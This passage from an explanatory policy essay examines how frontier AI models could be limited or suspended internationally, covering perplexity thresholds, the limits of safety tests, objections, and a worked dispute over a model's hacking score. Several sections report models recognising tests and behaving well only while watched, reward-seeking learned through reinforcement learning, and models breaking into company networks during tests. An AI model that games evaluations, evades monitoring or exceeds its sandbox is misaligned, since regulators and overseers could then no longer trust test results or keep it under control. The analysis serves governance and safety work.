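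The company wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives the correct next token the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, L is about 0.92. Lower values mean better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models that are very good at hacking and mathematics. Pachocki argues that ordinary tests soon become too easy, while this measure has stayed informative across model generations.

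Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity. IT之家 gives these figures from Kaplan's reply, with a general capability score in the last column.

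| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended.

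Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 80. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. A rule against going below 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would still need a common text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI used a snapshot of its own code, which outsiders can't use to check the figures.

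Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI proposed using it with other measures. A low value could trigger closer testing, as a sharp rise in exports does under CITES, but a high value would not exempt a model from testing. Kaplan's alternatives include testing finished models, testing whether a model can evade monitoring, and placing outside auditors inside companies.

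OpenAI's proposal is vaguest about enforcement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Pachocki has set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, the company concedes that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but it doesn't say whose judgment would count.

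| Design | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Disputes | How the stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A government supervises AI badly | An international body certifies; member states close their markets | Little detail | The country regains certification |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator | Little detail | Developers reach agreed safety thresholds |
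| Deployment corrections | An incident or a warning sign | The developer | Handled inside the company | Repair and review |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | An audit finds unacceptable risk | A network of safety institutes | Not specified in the outline | Presumably a better audit result |
| Amodei's plan | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safety | A US regulator | No procedure described | Better safety; the waiting period ends by itself unless extended |
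| OpenAI's limits | A model reaches a capability limit | Left open | Left open | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards |

### Downloaded copies and internal use

All these designs work best on a model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. An authority can order the developer to stop publishing new versions and ask websites to remove the files, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

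An authority therefore needs to act before the developer releases a model's weights. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a fault causing 50 units of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and an authority stops it after 30 days, the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 × 30 = 75 units. If the weights are public and stay in use for two years, it is 0.05 × 50 × 730 = 1,825 units. A small doubt that would justify a closer look at a hosted model could therefore justify delaying the release of an open one. The delay would be a real loss for researchers and small companies, who often choose open models because nobody can switch them off.

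A ban on sales also doesn't stop a developer from using a model internally. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's model reached the internet because of a mistake in setting up a security test. Google's model broke into three companies in May during another test, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A sales ban would not have prevented either break-in. The ban could even speed up a developer's research by freeing the computers that had been serving customers.

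Amodei's plan deals with training and internal use better than the others, because regulators could block both. To enforce such a block, they would need people or monitoring equipment inside the company. A foreign regulator asking for that access would be demanding much more than the chance to test a product that anyone can buy, and the company's home government may see it as a way to steal trade secrets.

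### What a safety test can show

Regulators would also have to rely on uncertain tests. The research group METR measures a model by how many hours a skilled person would need for the programming tasks it can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66. The range was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few to show where its abilities ended. If a treaty had set a limit of 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether this model was under it.

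Even a precise test result needs interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners get further with the model than without it. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify that a model is safe.

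A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive model might "play along" until it had passed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested. Kaplan says that Anthropic's larger recent models score better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour but are also better at noticing tests, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

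Suppose that 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 10 dangerous and 855 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave safely during it, the test catches only 45 per cent of them. Then 55 dangerous models pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 6 per cent.

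Models that can recognise tests are a particular problem for reinstatement. A failed test is still good evidence of danger, because a safe model is unlikely to fake dangerous behaviour. But a suspended developer will retrain its model and test it again, and the retraining may teach the model to recognise the test and pass it without becoming safer. A regulator should use new questions for the second test and, where possible, examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

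### Objections to the proposals

Critics often charge that large companies want rules that keep out smaller ones. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, argues that American developers face cheaper Chinese competition and want barriers that they will define themselves. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would not burden a small start-up until the start-up caught up with the leaders. By then, the leaders would have helped to write the tests. Public thresholds and testers with no ties to the developers would reduce this danger but not remove it.

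Desai also points out that regulators can't block models above a threshold until they can measure what the threshold is based on. That is a good reason to start with tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into a simulated network, instead of waiting for a general measure of intelligence.

Others worry about who would control the officials. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objecting that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses controlling whoever holds the kill switch. His objection is hard to dismiss because the order against Fable 5 relied on secret criteria. An international body could be less affected by one president's quarrels, but voters would find it harder to remove its officials. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion article, adds that a multinational regime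 could bring foreign restrictions on speech into the United States. A treaty limited to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons would give governments less opportunity to impose such restrictions.

The Blaze also recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. The example shows that developers can be wrong about danger, but it is a weaker argument against temporary stops, because OpenAI released the model later that year and the delay did little lasting damage.

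Competition with China is the strongest practical objection. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A 90-day suspension would use up a quarter to a half of that if Chinese developers kept working. The proposed waiting period would be less of a setback than a full stop, since the company could still sell the new model. Amodei also wants to keep China from buying the most advanced chips. But a country denied chips has less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so export controls may make the third of Amodei's steps harder.

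Some American politicians consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for GPT-6 Astra to be removed from public use if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). No test can guarantee safety, so this standard, taken literally, would ban all advanced models.

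Developers sometimes stop without being ordered to. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. The main value of an agreement would be to remove that uncertainty.

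### How far governments have gone

Governments have agreed to very few international rules that could be used to suspend a model. The EU has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which shows some interest in binding international rules. But the convention asks each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and it has no body that can order one. Scholefield and colleagues want a network that could be formed from existing safety institutes and similar bodies. Their list of places that had one by early 2025 includes the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China.

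In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken since a state visit in September 2026 to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline would let either government warn the other of an incident, but neither has agreed to act on such a warning.

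American law could change sooner. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled, but that Democratic leaders want a bill and their party will control both houses of Congress from January. The White House may still oppose them.

Progress depends heavily on these two countries because most of the leading developers are based there. This makes an agreement simpler in one way, since two governments could cover most frontier models, but it leaves other countries with little influence beyond closing their own markets.

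### When a foreign test and the home regulator disagree

Suppose the AI developer Larkfield releases a model called Kestrel. A foreign safety institute gives it 40 tasks that involve breaking into a simulated hospital network, and it completes 14, or 35 per cent. This exceeds the 25 per cent limit that the institute's country and Larkfield's home country have agreed on. Larkfield's home regulator runs its own 40 tasks, finds that Kestrel completes 8, or 20 per cent, and declares the model acceptable.

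With so few tasks, the 95 per cent range is about 20 to 50 per cent for the foreign result and 8 to 32 per cent for the home result. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Both ranges include the 25 per cent limit, so neither test proves that Kestrel is above or below it. The two governments may agree on every number and still disagree about whether to suspend Kestrel, because they never settled whether an authority must prove that a model exceeds the limit or the developer must prove that it is under it.

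The existing proposals differ on whether Kestrel would be suspended and who would decide. Under jurisdictional certification, Kestrel stays on sale unless the international organisation finds the home regulator incompetent. Under coordinated pausing, Larkfield and its rivals stop if they have agreed to accept the foreign institute's tests. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the network pause Kestrel, but two of the network's members disagree. Amodei's law would leave the decision to the home regulator, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would decide.

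The foreign government can block Kestrel in its territory while the dispute continues, as several countries did with the 737 MAX before the FAA acted. But this block would mostly put pressure on the developer, as the blocks on Grok did, because hackers elsewhere could still use Kestrel against the country's hospitals.

A workable procedure could be short. On day 1, the foreign institute sends the home regulator its tasks and full records, under an agreement to keep them secret. Larkfield temporarily sends all hacking-related requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with some requests to Fable. This affects most users little and applies everywhere. During the next week, each institute runs the other's tasks. If Kestrel does much worse on the same tasks in one laboratory than in the other, it may have recognised that it was being tested there, or one laboratory may have made a mistake.

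By day 14 a third institute, chosen by both governments before any dispute, gives Kestrel 400 new tasks. Suppose it completes 124, or 31 per cent. The whole range, now about 26.5 to 35.5 per cent, is above the limit, so Kestrel is over it whoever has the burden of proof. The home regulator suspends the hacking functions, and Larkfield can restore them once a retrained model passes a fresh set of tasks in two of the three laboratories. A result of 26 per cent would have left the limit inside the range, and the governments would have needed a rule for that case too. For hacking, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because victims can't undo a break-in and users can do without one function for a few more weeks.

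The home regulator may still refuse, perhaps because it doubts the third institute or because its government does not want to weaken a national champion. Other countries could then jointly close their markets to Larkfield, which would cost it far more than one country's block, and chip-producing countries could restrict its supplies. These measures might work against a company that depends on foreign customers, but they would be much less effective against a developer that sells mainly at home or has already published its weights.
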